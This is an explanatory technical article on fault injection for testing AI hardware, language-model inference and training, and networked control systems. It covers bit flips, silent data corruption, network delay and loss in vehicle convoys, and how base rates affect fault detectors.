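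A neural network computes its answer through millions or billions of multiplications and additions. A flipped bit can change a weight (a stored number set by training), an intermediate value that one layer passes to the next, or the result of a processor instruction. A changed weight can distort every later answer, while a changed intermediate value usually affects only one. An error in an instruction that calculates a memory address can make the processor read the wrong data or stop.

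Researchers sort the outcomes into three groups. In the first, the system masks the fault, for example because the program multiplies the damaged value by zero. In the second, called silent data corruption, the program produces a wrong output without any error signal. In the third, the program crashes or hangs.

Studies define a wrong output differently. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, call a silent error tolerable if the network's scores change but its chosen class does not, and critical if the class changes. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count any changed token (a word or part of one) in a language model's output as silent corruption, even if the sentence still means the same. The two papers' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

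### What one bit can do to a number

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The computer stores 0.2 with an exponent of 124 and a fraction of about 0.6, because 1.6 × 2⁻³ = 0.2. With the bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 31, single flips have these effects:

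| Flipped bit | Role | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.19999999 |
| 22 | Highest fraction bit | 0.1375 |
| 23 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| 29 | Second-highest exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 | Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| 31 | Sign | −0.2 |

When 0.2 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping bit 0 changes it by less than one part in ten million, which later rounding may erase. Flipping bit 30 raises the stored exponent from 124 to 252, multiplying the number by 2¹²⁸. Chai and colleagues traced one silent corruption to this second flip, which changed 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The huge value then spread through later calculations.

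Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in bit 30. Flipping that bit makes a number below 1 far larger, and it turns a number from 1 up to 2 into infinity or "not a number", a code for an invalid result. Bit 29 of 0.2 is 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to almost zero. That usually matters much less, because the number is often one term in a sum of hundreds or thousands.

### Where to inject the fault

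| Method | What it can reach | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model software | Weights and intermediate values | Low | Ignores how circuits absorb or spread faults |
| Instructions | Registers that a program uses on a real processor | Moderate | Cannot reach schedulers and other hidden parts |
| Circuit simulation | Storage elements (register-transfer level) or individual logic gates (gate level) | Very high | Needs the chip's design and suits only small programs |
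| Particle beam | Everything in the beam | Scarce beam time | Shows the outcome but little of the fault's path |

*TreeFI* (2026) points out that software injection needs no model of the hardware, so engineers can use it before the final chip exists. But *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that simulating faults in software can't reproduce a fault that sends the processor to the wrong instruction.

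Detailed simulation is slow. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues estimate that evaluating one configuration of matrix multiplication at a low level would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years on one simulator.

A beam, by contrast, accelerates natural exposure to neutrons. The beam that Coelho and colleagues used delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per hour at sea level, so one minute in it equals more than 1,800 years of natural exposure. At these rates, their 266 hours of testing equal 258 billion hours of natural exposure, or about 29 million years, rather than the 258 billion years they report.

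The measured error rate can differ several-fold depending on the fault-injection method. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected nearly 42 million faults into ten vision models that use 8-bit numbers, comparing bit flips in the software with bit flips in the registers of a simulated accelerator. The software flips changed the model's chosen class in 2.98% of cases. The register flips did so in only 0.55%, because the hardware masked many faults before they reached the software.

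Two vision transformers account for most of that gap. Their average fell from about 9.5% to 0.9%, while the average of the other eight models fell from about 1.4% to 0.5%. One of the transformers looked the most fragile of the ten models under software injection, but MobileNetV2 did under register injection.

Tonetto and colleagues simulated in detail only the small calculation that contained the fault, which made their register-level tests just 6% slower than software injection. However, they tested only the grid of multiply-and-add units, so their 0.55% figure excludes faults in the accelerator's memory and in its links to other components.

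Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They tested the object-detection network YOLOv3 on a graphics processor (GPU). Single-bit flips caused critical errors 3.5 times less often than a mix of four fault models when the network used 16-bit numbers, and 8.7 times less often when it used 32-bit numbers. The mix included faults that replaced a result in all 32 threads (parallel strands of a program) that a GPU runs together. Results from the mix were close to those from a neutron beam.

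That agreement is weaker support for the mix than it looks. The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each type, but there is no reason to expect the types to occur equally often in nature. They also tested only images on which the beam had already caused critical errors.

The two studies are still compatible. Flipping a bit in software skips the circuits that might have absorbed the fault or spread it to many values. This makes damage look both more likely and smaller than it would be, and the two errors may not cancel.

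### Language models at the instruction level

Chai and colleagues tested six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Their tool first recorded the instructions a model executed. It then picked an instruction at random, flipped a bit in one of its input registers during a new run, and compared the output with the fault-free text.

With one fault per run, 21.7% of runs went wrong on average, and with eight faults 85.6% did. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of spoiling a run, eight would spoil 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9% of runs. This nearly matches the observed figure, so on this measure the faults show no sign of interacting. Eight random faults during one answer would be extremely unlikely in normal operation.

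The researchers next chose which bit to flip and made 500 runs for each position they tested. Flips in bits 0 to 28 caused silent corruption in at most about 1% of runs, but flips in bit 30 caused it in about 24% of runs of the GPT2 and Llama 3.2 models. Crashes were common at every position. Even flips in bit 0, which do almost no harm in the model's numbers, caused crashes in 26.4% of runs, probably because registers also hold memory addresses and changing the lowest bit of an address can make it invalid.

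Of the 200 cases of silent corruption the researchers examined, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, as when the processor wrote a correct value to the wrong place. The output layer, which chooses the next token, was the most sensitive part of every model.

Within each family, the larger model had fewer abnormal runs overall, but it was more reliable in only 7 of 18 comparisons by task. The researchers tested language modelling and summarization on a single passage each, so some of these differences may reflect the passage more than the task.

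### Broken gates in a graphics processor

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA and Duke University (2026) simulated the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU reduced to two of its processing cores. In each run they fixed one signal permanently at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect or wear might. They then ran one of 63 short programs, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The campaign took more than three million simulator hours.

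The faults caused about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 detected errors or hangs. The silent cases contained 600 million wrong values:

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero instead of the correct number | 50.68% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |
| Other changed bits | 48.31% |

Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the values in the last row, and therefore less than a fifth of all wrong values. High-order bits changed less often than low-order bits. Wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, because many threads share the same circuits.

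Tung and colleagues set the output memory to zero before each run, so a fault that prevented the processor from writing a result left a zero there. In a working vehicle or factory, the same memory might still hold the previous result. The fault could then produce an old but plausible answer, which is harder to notice than a zero.

The percentages are also shares of values rather than of faults. Each silent case contained 24,000 wrong values on average, so a few faults in control circuits, which often corrupted 20–75% of a core's output, can affect the percentages more than many faults that each did little damage. The researchers also first discarded faults that their programs were unlikely to reveal, so the results don't show how likely a random defect is to corrupt data.

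### What this means for single-bit campaigns

A campaign that flips one randomly chosen bit per run leaves out most of the corruption that Tung and colleagues observed. It never damages a whole block of results, so it can miss failures that occur only when many values are wrong at once. It also flips exponent bits a quarter of the time in 32-bit floating-point numbers, although the simulated defects affected those bits least. Such a campaign could therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate from permanent defects, and more flips would not correct the error.

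Checks that look only for infinity or "not a number" catch nearly every case in some single-bit experiments on exponents, but they would have flagged only about 1% of the wrong values in the GPU simulation.

Tung and colleagues propose that software injectors draw the type of corruption, the number of flipped bits and the spacing of wrong values from the measured distributions. They have not yet tried this on a complete neural network. Small numbers of erroneous zeros may have fairly mild effects. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues set one result to zero in all 32 threads of a group, only 4.0% of the faults changed the output of YOLOv3 using 32-bit numbers.

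Single-bit flips are still a reasonable model of a particle strike on unprotected memory, but the gate-level distributions don't suit every other fault. *CREATE* (2026) modelled circuits running at too low a voltage, where signals can arrive after the clock edge that should capture them. The highest bits failed most often because carries in an addition travel furthest to reach them. Engineers therefore need to decide which physical cause they are testing before they choose which bits to flip.

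### Silent corruption during training

An error during training can remain in the model, unlike a wrong answer, which affects one decision. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training language models on a single GPU. In their first experiment, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

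The stage of training at which an error occurred mattered even more. Errors in the forward pass, when the model makes predictions, had little lasting effect. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how to change each weight, so an error directly affects the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to set the size of later changes.

A common safeguard multiplies these changes by τ/G when their overall size G exceeds a limit τ. This prevented most of the severe damage, but if a fault makes G infinite, the multiplier becomes zero and the program loses everything it learned in that step.

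The researchers then trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. The table shows the final loss, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Condition | 60 million parameters | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with suspicious steps repeated | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

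The faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Repeating a step whenever the weights changed by an unusual amount restored the normal result, and checking for such changes slowed training by about 1%.

Altenbernd and colleagues ran a stress test, injecting faults at a far higher rate than has been reported for large training systems and targeting two of the most sensitive operations. They also switched the faults off during repeated steps, so every repeat ran without injected faults. A defect that is still active could also corrupt the repeated step, and the program would then need to run that step on a different processor.

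The danger for a factory is receiving a model whose weights are already damaged. Fault injection on the finished model would not reveal the damage, because the reference runs would use the same weights. Engineers would have to test the model's accuracy on data with known answers.

### Smaller models and processors

Processors in vehicles and factories often run smaller models with 8-bit integers. Flipping the top bit of such an integer changes it by 128 steps on a 256-step scale, which is a large error but far smaller than the jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ caused by flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit floating-point number. The extreme sensitivity of bit 30 therefore doesn't apply to these models, and neither do memory patterns that come from running 32 threads together. Higher bits still usually matter more, and tests still need to include faults that damage several values.

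Processors for safety-critical vehicle functions often have error-correcting memory and two cores that run the same instructions in lockstep and compare results, as Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) describe in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*. An AI accelerator beside them may have neither of these protections. The input buffers of the Coral accelerator that Coelho and colleagues tested have no error protection.

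Redundant computation can greatly reduce the share of faults that cause wrong results. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) simulated a small accelerator for satellites, with 100,000 fault injections in each test scenario. Without protection, 6.5–7.6% of injected faults led to a wrong result, compared with about 0.2% with redundant computation.

The balance between crashes and silent errors depends partly on which hardware is exposed to the beam. Crashes and hangs outnumbered silent errors in every GPU configuration that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested. In earlier tests of the Coral accelerator, Coelho and colleagues found mostly silent errors, but they kept its host computer, a Raspberry Pi, out of the beam. Those tests therefore did not cover faults in the host, which a complete device also has to survive.

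In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed protons at a small Linux board whose accelerator classified ten images repeatedly in blocks of 100. The work stopped altogether seven times. Two of these interruptions required restarting the program, four required rebooting or resetting the board, and one ended after a sequence that included cutting the power.

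The board twice kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. It still produced an answer every 23–24 milliseconds, the program reported no error and the power readings looked normal. The episode lasted about 0.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 54 km/h to travel 14 metres.

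The episode ended only because the researchers reloaded the accelerator after every block. The next block failed to finish, so nobody knows whether reloading cured the fault. The researchers recorded the predicted classes for only 62 of the 92 blocks they started, so they may have missed other episodes. Memon and colleagues suggest periodically giving the accelerator an input with a known answer. They did not test this check, which would work equally well in a factory.

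Small models that keep learning on the device may face an additional risk. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a small network that recognizes handwritten digits kept learning while exposed to a neutron beam. Its accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes but fell abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours. The researchers did no four-hour runs with learning turned off, so they can't tell whether learning made the damage worse.

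### Late and missing results

A processor can also fail by delivering a correct answer too late. If a robot must receive a stop command within 100 milliseconds, a correct command after 150 milliseconds is a failure. Classifying runs as masked, silent or crashed overlooks this. Tung and colleagues count a run as hung only if it takes more than twice as long as the fault-free run, so a correct result that takes 1.9 times as long counts as harmless. This threshold is sensible for studying data corruption but unsuitable for testing a controller.

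Results can arrive late even when no component is broken. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* lists several causes, including a processor that slows down to avoid overheating, competition for storage, and software that moves the model from the accelerator to the main processor. Some of these delays appear only after several minutes, so a short test on a cool device will miss them.

Moving a model to another processor can slow it greatly. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), the same model took an average of 10.6 milliseconds on a GPU and 104.0 milliseconds on the main processor. If a camera sent an image every 100 milliseconds, the GPU would keep up, but the main processor would fall 4 milliseconds further behind with each image and be more than two seconds behind after a minute. The software could keep up by discarding about 4% of the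 images. In the FaultGene driving tests, losing 5% of images made about a quarter of overtaking attempts fail.

A low mean computation time can hide missed deadlines. If a controller needs ten results a second and 1% are late, it misses a deadline every ten seconds on average. Testers should therefore report the share of missed deadlines and the longest delay.

A stalled device may be unable to time itself. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) describes a useful alternative, in which the computer sends an electrical pulse for each calculation and a separate instrument measures the pulse's length. The measurement includes operating system delays, which a controller would also experience. Three runs under heavy storage traffic each failed in a different way, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be well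 below 50%.

Engineers handle missing results with a watchdog, a timer that restarts the program or the computer when it stops responding. A watchdog would have caught the seven interruptions on the irradiated board but not the 39 false bird detections, because those results arrived on time. When the computer restarts, Linux needs about a minute to boot on such a board, so a controller that relies on the board must be able to act safely without about 2,500 expected results.

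## Network experiments with delayed, lost and corrupted messages

A result that leaves the processor on time can still be delayed, corrupted or lost in the network. Engineers test for this by interfering with the messages while leaving the sensors, models and processors intact.

| Fault | What happens to the messages | What the fault model must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | All arrive equally late | Length of the delay |
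| Varying delay | Lateness changes from message to message | Range, and how fast it changes |
| Random loss | Each disappears with the same probability, independently of the others | Probability |
| Clustered loss | Several in a row disappear | Average loss and typical length of a gap |
| Reordering | A newer message overtakes an older one | How often, and by how much |
| Corruption | The content changes | Which part changes, and how |
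| Congestion | Messages queue on an overloaded link, and some disappear when the queue is full | Competing traffic and queue size |
| Disconnected node | One node can neither send nor receive | Which node, and for how long |
| Divided network | Groups of nodes lose contact with each other but not among themselves | Where the split runs, and for how long |

Some of these faults cause others. If one message takes 300 milliseconds and the next, sent 100 milliseconds later, takes 50, the second arrives 150 milliseconds before the first. A controller that acts on whichever message came last would then replace new data with old. Corruption often causes loss, because most network protocols attach a checksum to each message and discard any that fail the check. Data damaged before the sender computes the checksum still reaches the receiver.

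A divided network can do more harm than a failed node because both parts keep working. In the small factory, the cloud server might lose contact with a node and give its batch to a second node while the first is still processing it. Both nodes could then send instructions to the printer.

### Why clustered losses are harder on a controller

Suppose a controller is sent ten messages a second over a link that loses 10% of them. The controller has to stop if five in a row are lost.

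If the losses are independent, a gap starts at 9% of messages (0.9 × 0.1, because the previous message must have arrived). The chance that the next four messages are also lost is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The controller therefore stops about once in 111,000 messages, or roughly every three hours.

Suppose instead that the same 10% of messages are lost in gaps that average five messages, with an 80% chance after each lost message that the next is lost too. A gap starts at 2% of messages, and 0.8⁴ = 41% of gaps last at least five messages, so the controller stops about once every 122 messages, or every 12 seconds.

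Readers can't tell these two links apart if a test report gives only the average loss. Clustered loss causes fewer separate gaps, so it isn't worse for every system. But most controllers can bridge a short gap by reusing the last value, while long gaps make them fail.

### Emulation, co-simulation and clocks

In network emulation, the real programs run on real machines, and software on the path between them delays, drops or alters packets. This tests the programs' actual timeouts. *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (Malik, 2026) describes one emulation tool, NetLoiter, which other researchers used on a remote-driving system. According to Malik, emulation usually works through a cable, so it doesn't fully reproduce the variability of a radio link.

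Co-simulation couples a network simulator to a simulator of the physical process. *ComFASE* (Malik, Maleki and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source tool that does this for vehicles. One simulator simulates the vehicles' movement and another calculates when each radio message arrives. After a reference run, ComFASE runs the scenario normally until the fault's chosen start time, changes the network settings for the duration of the fault, then restores them and continues to the end.

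*Simulation-Based Fault and Attack Injection at System-level*, a method description from the European research project VALU3S, also covers simulator crashes. After a crash, engineers store the run's results, reset the simulator and start the next run. They should report crashed runs too, because the most severe faults may be the ones that crash the simulator.

The coupled simulators must keep the same simulated time. If the vehicle simulator has reached 10 seconds while the network simulator is still at 9, a message sent at 9.5 seconds reaches the vehicle half a second late, adding a delay that the experimenters did not inject.

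Synchronization is harder when one side is real software, which can't pause. Malik connected a real remote-driving program to a network simulator that normally runs much faster than real time. If a simulator ran ten times too fast, an injected one-second delay would last only 100 milliseconds for the program, too short to activate a safety function with a 150-millisecond limit. Malik derived a conversion between simulated and real time, but the safety functions still sometimes activated slightly earlier or later than expected.

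Engineers can also disturb a real radio link. Jamming public frequencies is illegal in the European Union, so Malik worked in a shielded chamber, sending live video over SRT, which resends lost packets, and UDP, which does not. SRT delivered more undamaged frames than UDP but permanently lost more frames, especially with encryption. A mechanism that improves reliability on a good link may therefore reduce it on a bad one.

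### Vehicles in convoy

Vehicles in a convoy drive close together and send each other their speed and acceleration. Malik and colleagues simulated four vehicles that exchanged messages ten times a second while the leader sped up and slowed down in a regular wave. They delayed the messages to and from the second vehicle, testing every combination of 25 start times, 15 delays (0.2 to 3 seconds) and 30 durations (1 to 30 seconds).

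Of the 11,250 runs, 5,923 (53%) ended in a collision, as did all 25 runs in which messages were blocked until the end. The 53% depends heavily on the chosen fault durations. Collisions hardly became more frequent once the fault lasted longer than four seconds, and 26 of the 30 durations were longer than that. Testing only short faults would have produced a lower percentage.

Most faults that began while the leader was accelerating hard ended in a collision, because the vehicles behind kept accelerating on old data after the leader had begun to brake. Faults that began when acceleration was close to zero were mostly harmless. In 35% of the collisions, it was the third or fourth vehicle that ran into the one ahead, not the vehicle with the delayed messages.

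These vehicles had no protection against lost messages. Their controller was a fixed formula rather than a learned model, so the experiment shows how stale data affects a convoy but not an AI system.

In later tests with radio noise, Malik found that vehicles using the same type of controller collided in 1,475 of 3,575 runs. Malik then added a fallback. If no message arrives within 100 milliseconds, the normal interval between messages, the vehicle switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which measures the distance ahead by radar. This version prevented collisions under both partial and total loss of communication.

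Switching is the risky part because the vehicles are still close together. Two vehicles travelling 5 metres apart at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) will touch if they brake equally hard but the rear one starts 0.2 seconds later, because it travels 5 metres in that time. With messages every 0.1 seconds, the rear vehicle has to react after missing one or two. Hasan et al. therefore argue in *PlatoonSAFE* that a convoy must be able to reach a fail-safe state, and that tests of this ability must include wireless links whose quality varies over time.

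### Remote driving and the record of a fallback

Malik also tested software that lets an operator drive a car remotely. The program in the car has two safety functions. When the delay exceeds 150 milliseconds, it brakes fully until the delay returns to normal. After 1,500 milliseconds without communication, it stops the car and ends the connection.

Malik ran 1,680 simulations with delayed messages. About 45% ended in disconnection, 31% triggered braking, 7% changed the car's speed slightly and 16% had no visible effect. Delays below 150 milliseconds had no effect, as intended. In another 23 runs, Malik blocked the messages completely, and the car disconnected within about three seconds each time. The safety functions performed well, although three seconds is a long time in traffic. A car at 54 km/h covers about 45 metres in that time if nothing slows it down.

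Testers need to record when the link failed, when the system detected the failure, what it did next and how it behaved when the link came back, because a count of collisions would miss much of this behaviour. For example, a car with this rule could repeatedly brake hard and release the brakes if the delay hovers around 150 milliseconds. Full braking may also cause a crash when another car follows closely, which a simulation of an empty road can't show.

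For a learned model, the record should include the age of each input when the model used it. Otherwise an error caused by old data looks just like a model error.

### When the messages are the model's inputs

Vehicles can share what they perceive, so one car can detect a pedestrian that only another car's sensors can pick up. In many such systems, each car sends intermediate results from its neural network, and the receiving car's network combines them with its own. A communication fault therefore becomes a fault in the model's input data. Late messages give the past positions of objects, and lost messages leave information about parts of the scene missing.

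In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They recorded sensor data from three cars and a roadside unit, and the performance of the radio links between them. They tested several detection methods, first with an unlimited network and then with the measured radio performance. The table shows four of these methods, with all three partners sharing data. Accuracy is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. A detected position counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one.

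| Method | Data per frame | Time to send it | Accuracy, unlimited network | Accuracy, real radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

CoSDH has the highest score of the four methods with the real radio because it sends the least data, although it has the lowest score with the unlimited network. Someone relying on the usual benchmarks would therefore have chosen the wrong method for the real radio.

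Wu, Mo and colleagues report that accuracy is up to 49% lower over the radio, but their own results show a larger drop. V2VNet's score falls by 69%, from 0.75 to 0.23. The 49% figure seems to be the difference in percentage points between scores of 0.81 and 0.32, which use a looser definition of a correct detection.

A car working alone scored between 0.18 and 0.24, so V2VNet gained almost nothing from three partners. V2VNet scored higher (0.33) with only the roadside unit, because each additional partner uses the same radio channel and delays all the data.

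In a further experiment, the researchers cut the data to less than the radio could carry, but the link still lost 38% of packets and accuracy stayed below that of the unlimited network. All these tests used recorded drives, so they measured how well the models detected objects, not whether a car would have crashed.

Lost data can also cause errors beyond those due to the missing information. In *LR-V2X*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) replaced lost parts of a message with zeros and found that the result differed statistically from anything in the training data. Their method instead estimates the missing parts from the data that arrived and the receiving car's view. With 90% of packets lost, it was the most accurate overall of the methods they compared, although they had trained it only on complete messages. Testers of such a method should count invented objects separately, because it can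 fill gaps with objects that aren't there.

In their main tests, Yang and colleagues dropped each packet independently, the easier case in the earlier example, but they also tested clustered loss. A method that copes with one communication fault may not cope with another. *Sparse2comm* (2026) compares several methods on the same driving data and finds that those designed for late messages or misaligned positions often lose their advantage when packets are lost or several faults occur together. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but factorial experiments would lead one to expect the same result.

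### A power grid with learning controllers

Siddique and Zafar (2025), in *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids*, simulated a standard test grid with 33 connection points, called buses, and added solar panels, a wind generator, batteries and charging cars. Three learning controllers propose actions based on readings from the buses, and a supervisor picks the one with the lowest cost. The simulation ran for 6,000 time steps with these network faults:

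| Fault | Setting | Justification given |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0–250 ms in one passage, 0 to 3 steps or "20–120 ms" in another | Practical conditions |
| Loss | 5% of packets, independently | Typical congestion and interference |
| False data | Voltage off by up to 3% of its nominal value, frequency by −0.15 to +0.18 Hz, with 4% probability during attacks | None |

Siddique and Zafar call their settings realistic but cite no measurements to support them. The car radios in the CooperScene experiment lost 38% of packets. A power grid uses different equipment and may well lose fewer, but the plausible range is so wide that a claim of "typical" settings needs a source.

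The delay settings also conflict with the rest of the simulation. If three steps last 120 milliseconds, 6,000 steps cover only four minutes, yet the results show daily cycles of sunshine and demand. For 6,000 steps to cover one day, each step would have to last about 14 seconds, and a three-step delay would then last about 43 seconds. The sensors also report once a second. It is therefore unclear how old the controllers' data were.

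When a packet is lost, the controller receives the grid's state from the previous step. According to the published formula, this is the true state, without noise or false data, even if the previous packet was also lost. But a delayed packet can be three steps old and contain false data. If the program follows the formula, the controller can therefore have better information when a packet is lost than when it arrives, and its information at any step of a long outage is no worse than after a single loss.

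The main measure of success is a resilience index, which Siddique and Zafar define by how closely the grid's state follows its normal course. They publish a snapshot of 32 buses, and for every one of them the index matches a different formula to within rounding:

index = 1 − 2 × (loss rate) − (delay in milliseconds)/10,000

For bus 2, for instance, a loss rate of 0.02418 and a delay of 44.638 milliseconds give 0.94718, which is the published value. An index calculated this way depends only on the network, so it would be the same with any controller. In the full simulation, the average index mostly stays between 0.95 and 1, which Siddique and Zafar take as a sign that the controllers recover well from disturbances. If those values come from the same formula, they are not evidence that the controllers recover well.

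The snapshot also shows six voltages outside the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value. Siddique and Zafar don't report a reference run without network faults or separate results for different levels of delay or loss. The study describes a reasonable way to build such an experiment, but it doesn't establish how well learning controllers tolerate network faults.

### Faults that hit many nodes at once

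Network faults often share a cause. A failed switch, a power cut or a faulty software update can disconnect many nodes at once, and radio interference affects every receiver in range. Campaigns that inject faults independently almost never produce these simultaneous failures. If a campaign disconnects each of five nodes in 5% of runs, independently, all five go down together in about one run in three million. Even the factorial experiment on the manufacturing testbed disrupted at most two links at a time.

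Assuming that outages are independent also makes backup links look more reliable than they are. Suppose two links are each down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from a cause that takes down both at once, that rises to about nine and a half hours.

In *Resilience in Industrial Internet of Things Systems*, Wu, Miao and colleagues (2022) found signs of such clustering in more than 500 faults at satellite base stations in two Chinese provinces. Because they counted faults by city, part of the pattern may only reflect where the stations are.

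The remedy is to inject the shared cause as a separate fault. In a factorial design, the switch's state would be one factor with two levels, "working" and "failed", and setting it to "failed" would disconnect every node behind the switch.

Interfering with every vehicle at once can cause only slightly more collisions than interfering with the most vulnerable one. Malik used interference to weaken the radio signals in the four-vehicle convoy. Collisions occurred in 7% of runs when the interference targeted only the second vehicle, 26% when it targeted only the last, and 27.5% when it targeted all of them. The last vehicle accounted for most of the danger because it is furthest from the leader and receives the leader's signal most weakly.

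The position of the affected vehicles can matter as well as their number. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a convoy simulation in which an attack forced two vehicles to hold their speed regardless of traffic. When the two vehicles were adjacent, the disturbance spread and led to a collision after about 16 seconds for combustion-engine vehicles and 20 seconds for electric vehicles.

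Testers can easily overlook a shared time signal as a common cause of failure. Nodes calculate a message's age by comparing its timestamp with their own clock. If they lose the shared signal, their clocks drift apart, and a message from a node whose clock is one second fast looks one second newer than it is. Every fallback that depends on detecting old data can then fail at the same time, even though messages still arrive normally.

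## How often hazards should occur in a test

Faults are rare in a well-run factory, which makes them slow to study. If a fault affects one task in 1,000 and each task takes six minutes, engineers wait about 100 hours for each fault and about seven months for 50. The wait grows as the system becomes safer, a problem that Liu and Feng (2024) describe for self-driving cars in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

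Injecting faults more often shortens the wait for each one, but it can also change the results. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the training of a small language model at four rates. Without faults, the model's loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 | 3.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 | 0.03 |
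| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 | 0.00 |

Someone who tested only with a fault at every step and divided the damage by ten would predict an increase of 0.31 for a fault at one step in ten. The actual increase was 0.47, about 50% higher. With a fault at every step, training had no time to recover and the damage levelled off, so the harm per fault was smaller than at the lower rate.

### The two-in-five rule

Zeng and colleagues wanted their manufacturing testbed to imitate real production, where hazards (their word for the injected faults) are infrequent. As a compromise, they ran five tasks for each of the 1,458 scenarios and allowed faults in at most two of the five. This limit is still very high. All but one of the scenarios include a fault, so up to 2 × 1,457 = 2,914 of the 7,290 tasks, or about 40%, could contain one. A real factory with that fault rate would probably halt production for repairs.

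The rule also doesn't limit how many faults a single task contains. A full factorial design uses every level equally often, so each of the six three-level factors is abnormal in two thirds of the scenarios, and noise, which has two levels, is abnormal in half. The average scenario therefore has 6 × 2/3 + 1/2 = 4.5 of the seven faults. Only 13 scenarios have exactly one fault (two for each three-level factor and one for noise).

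By comparison, in a factory where each of the seven faults independently affects 1% of tasks, 0.99⁷ = 93.2% of tasks have no fault and 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶ = 6.6% have exactly one. About 97% of the tasks with any fault therefore have just one.

| Faults present at once | Share of the testbed's fault scenarios | Share of fault cases at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 0.05% |
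| 4 or more | 79.1% | 0.0005% |

Zeng and colleagues trained a diagnostic model on these tasks. Failed sensors are the only fault in two scenarios, which account for at most four tasks in the experiment. With five-fold cross-validation, that is less than one task per test set on average. The model's F1 score of 0.90 for failed sensors is therefore almost no evidence of how well it recognizes a failed sensor when nothing else is wrong, which would be the usual case in a factory.

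The difference could be large. A detector might flag 97% of tasks with several faults but only 60% of tasks with one. It would then catch about 97% of fault cases in the testbed's mix of scenarios, but about 61% in the factory with seven independent faults.

The design is still suitable for producing training data, because a model needs many examples of each fault to learn from. However, the test scores can mislead readers who treat them as a forecast of performance in production.

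### What the base rate does to an alarm

A detector will look much better in a test with many hazards than in operation, even if it recognizes single and multiple faults equally well. The table shows the results over 100,000 tasks for a detector that catches 95% of tasks with a hazard and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It compares three base rates, where the base rate is how often the hazard really occurs.

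| | 40% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a hazard | 40,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 38,000 | 950 | 95 |
| Missed hazards | 2,000 | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 3,000 | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 93% | 16% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, operators would get about 54 alarms for every real hazard the detector found, and they would probably soon stop responding. Yet the detector distinguishes the two kinds of task just as well as it did at a base rate of 40%.

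The F1 score, which Zeng and colleagues used to judge their diagnostic model, falls along with the precision. If testers also report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, readers can work out the precision for their own factory.

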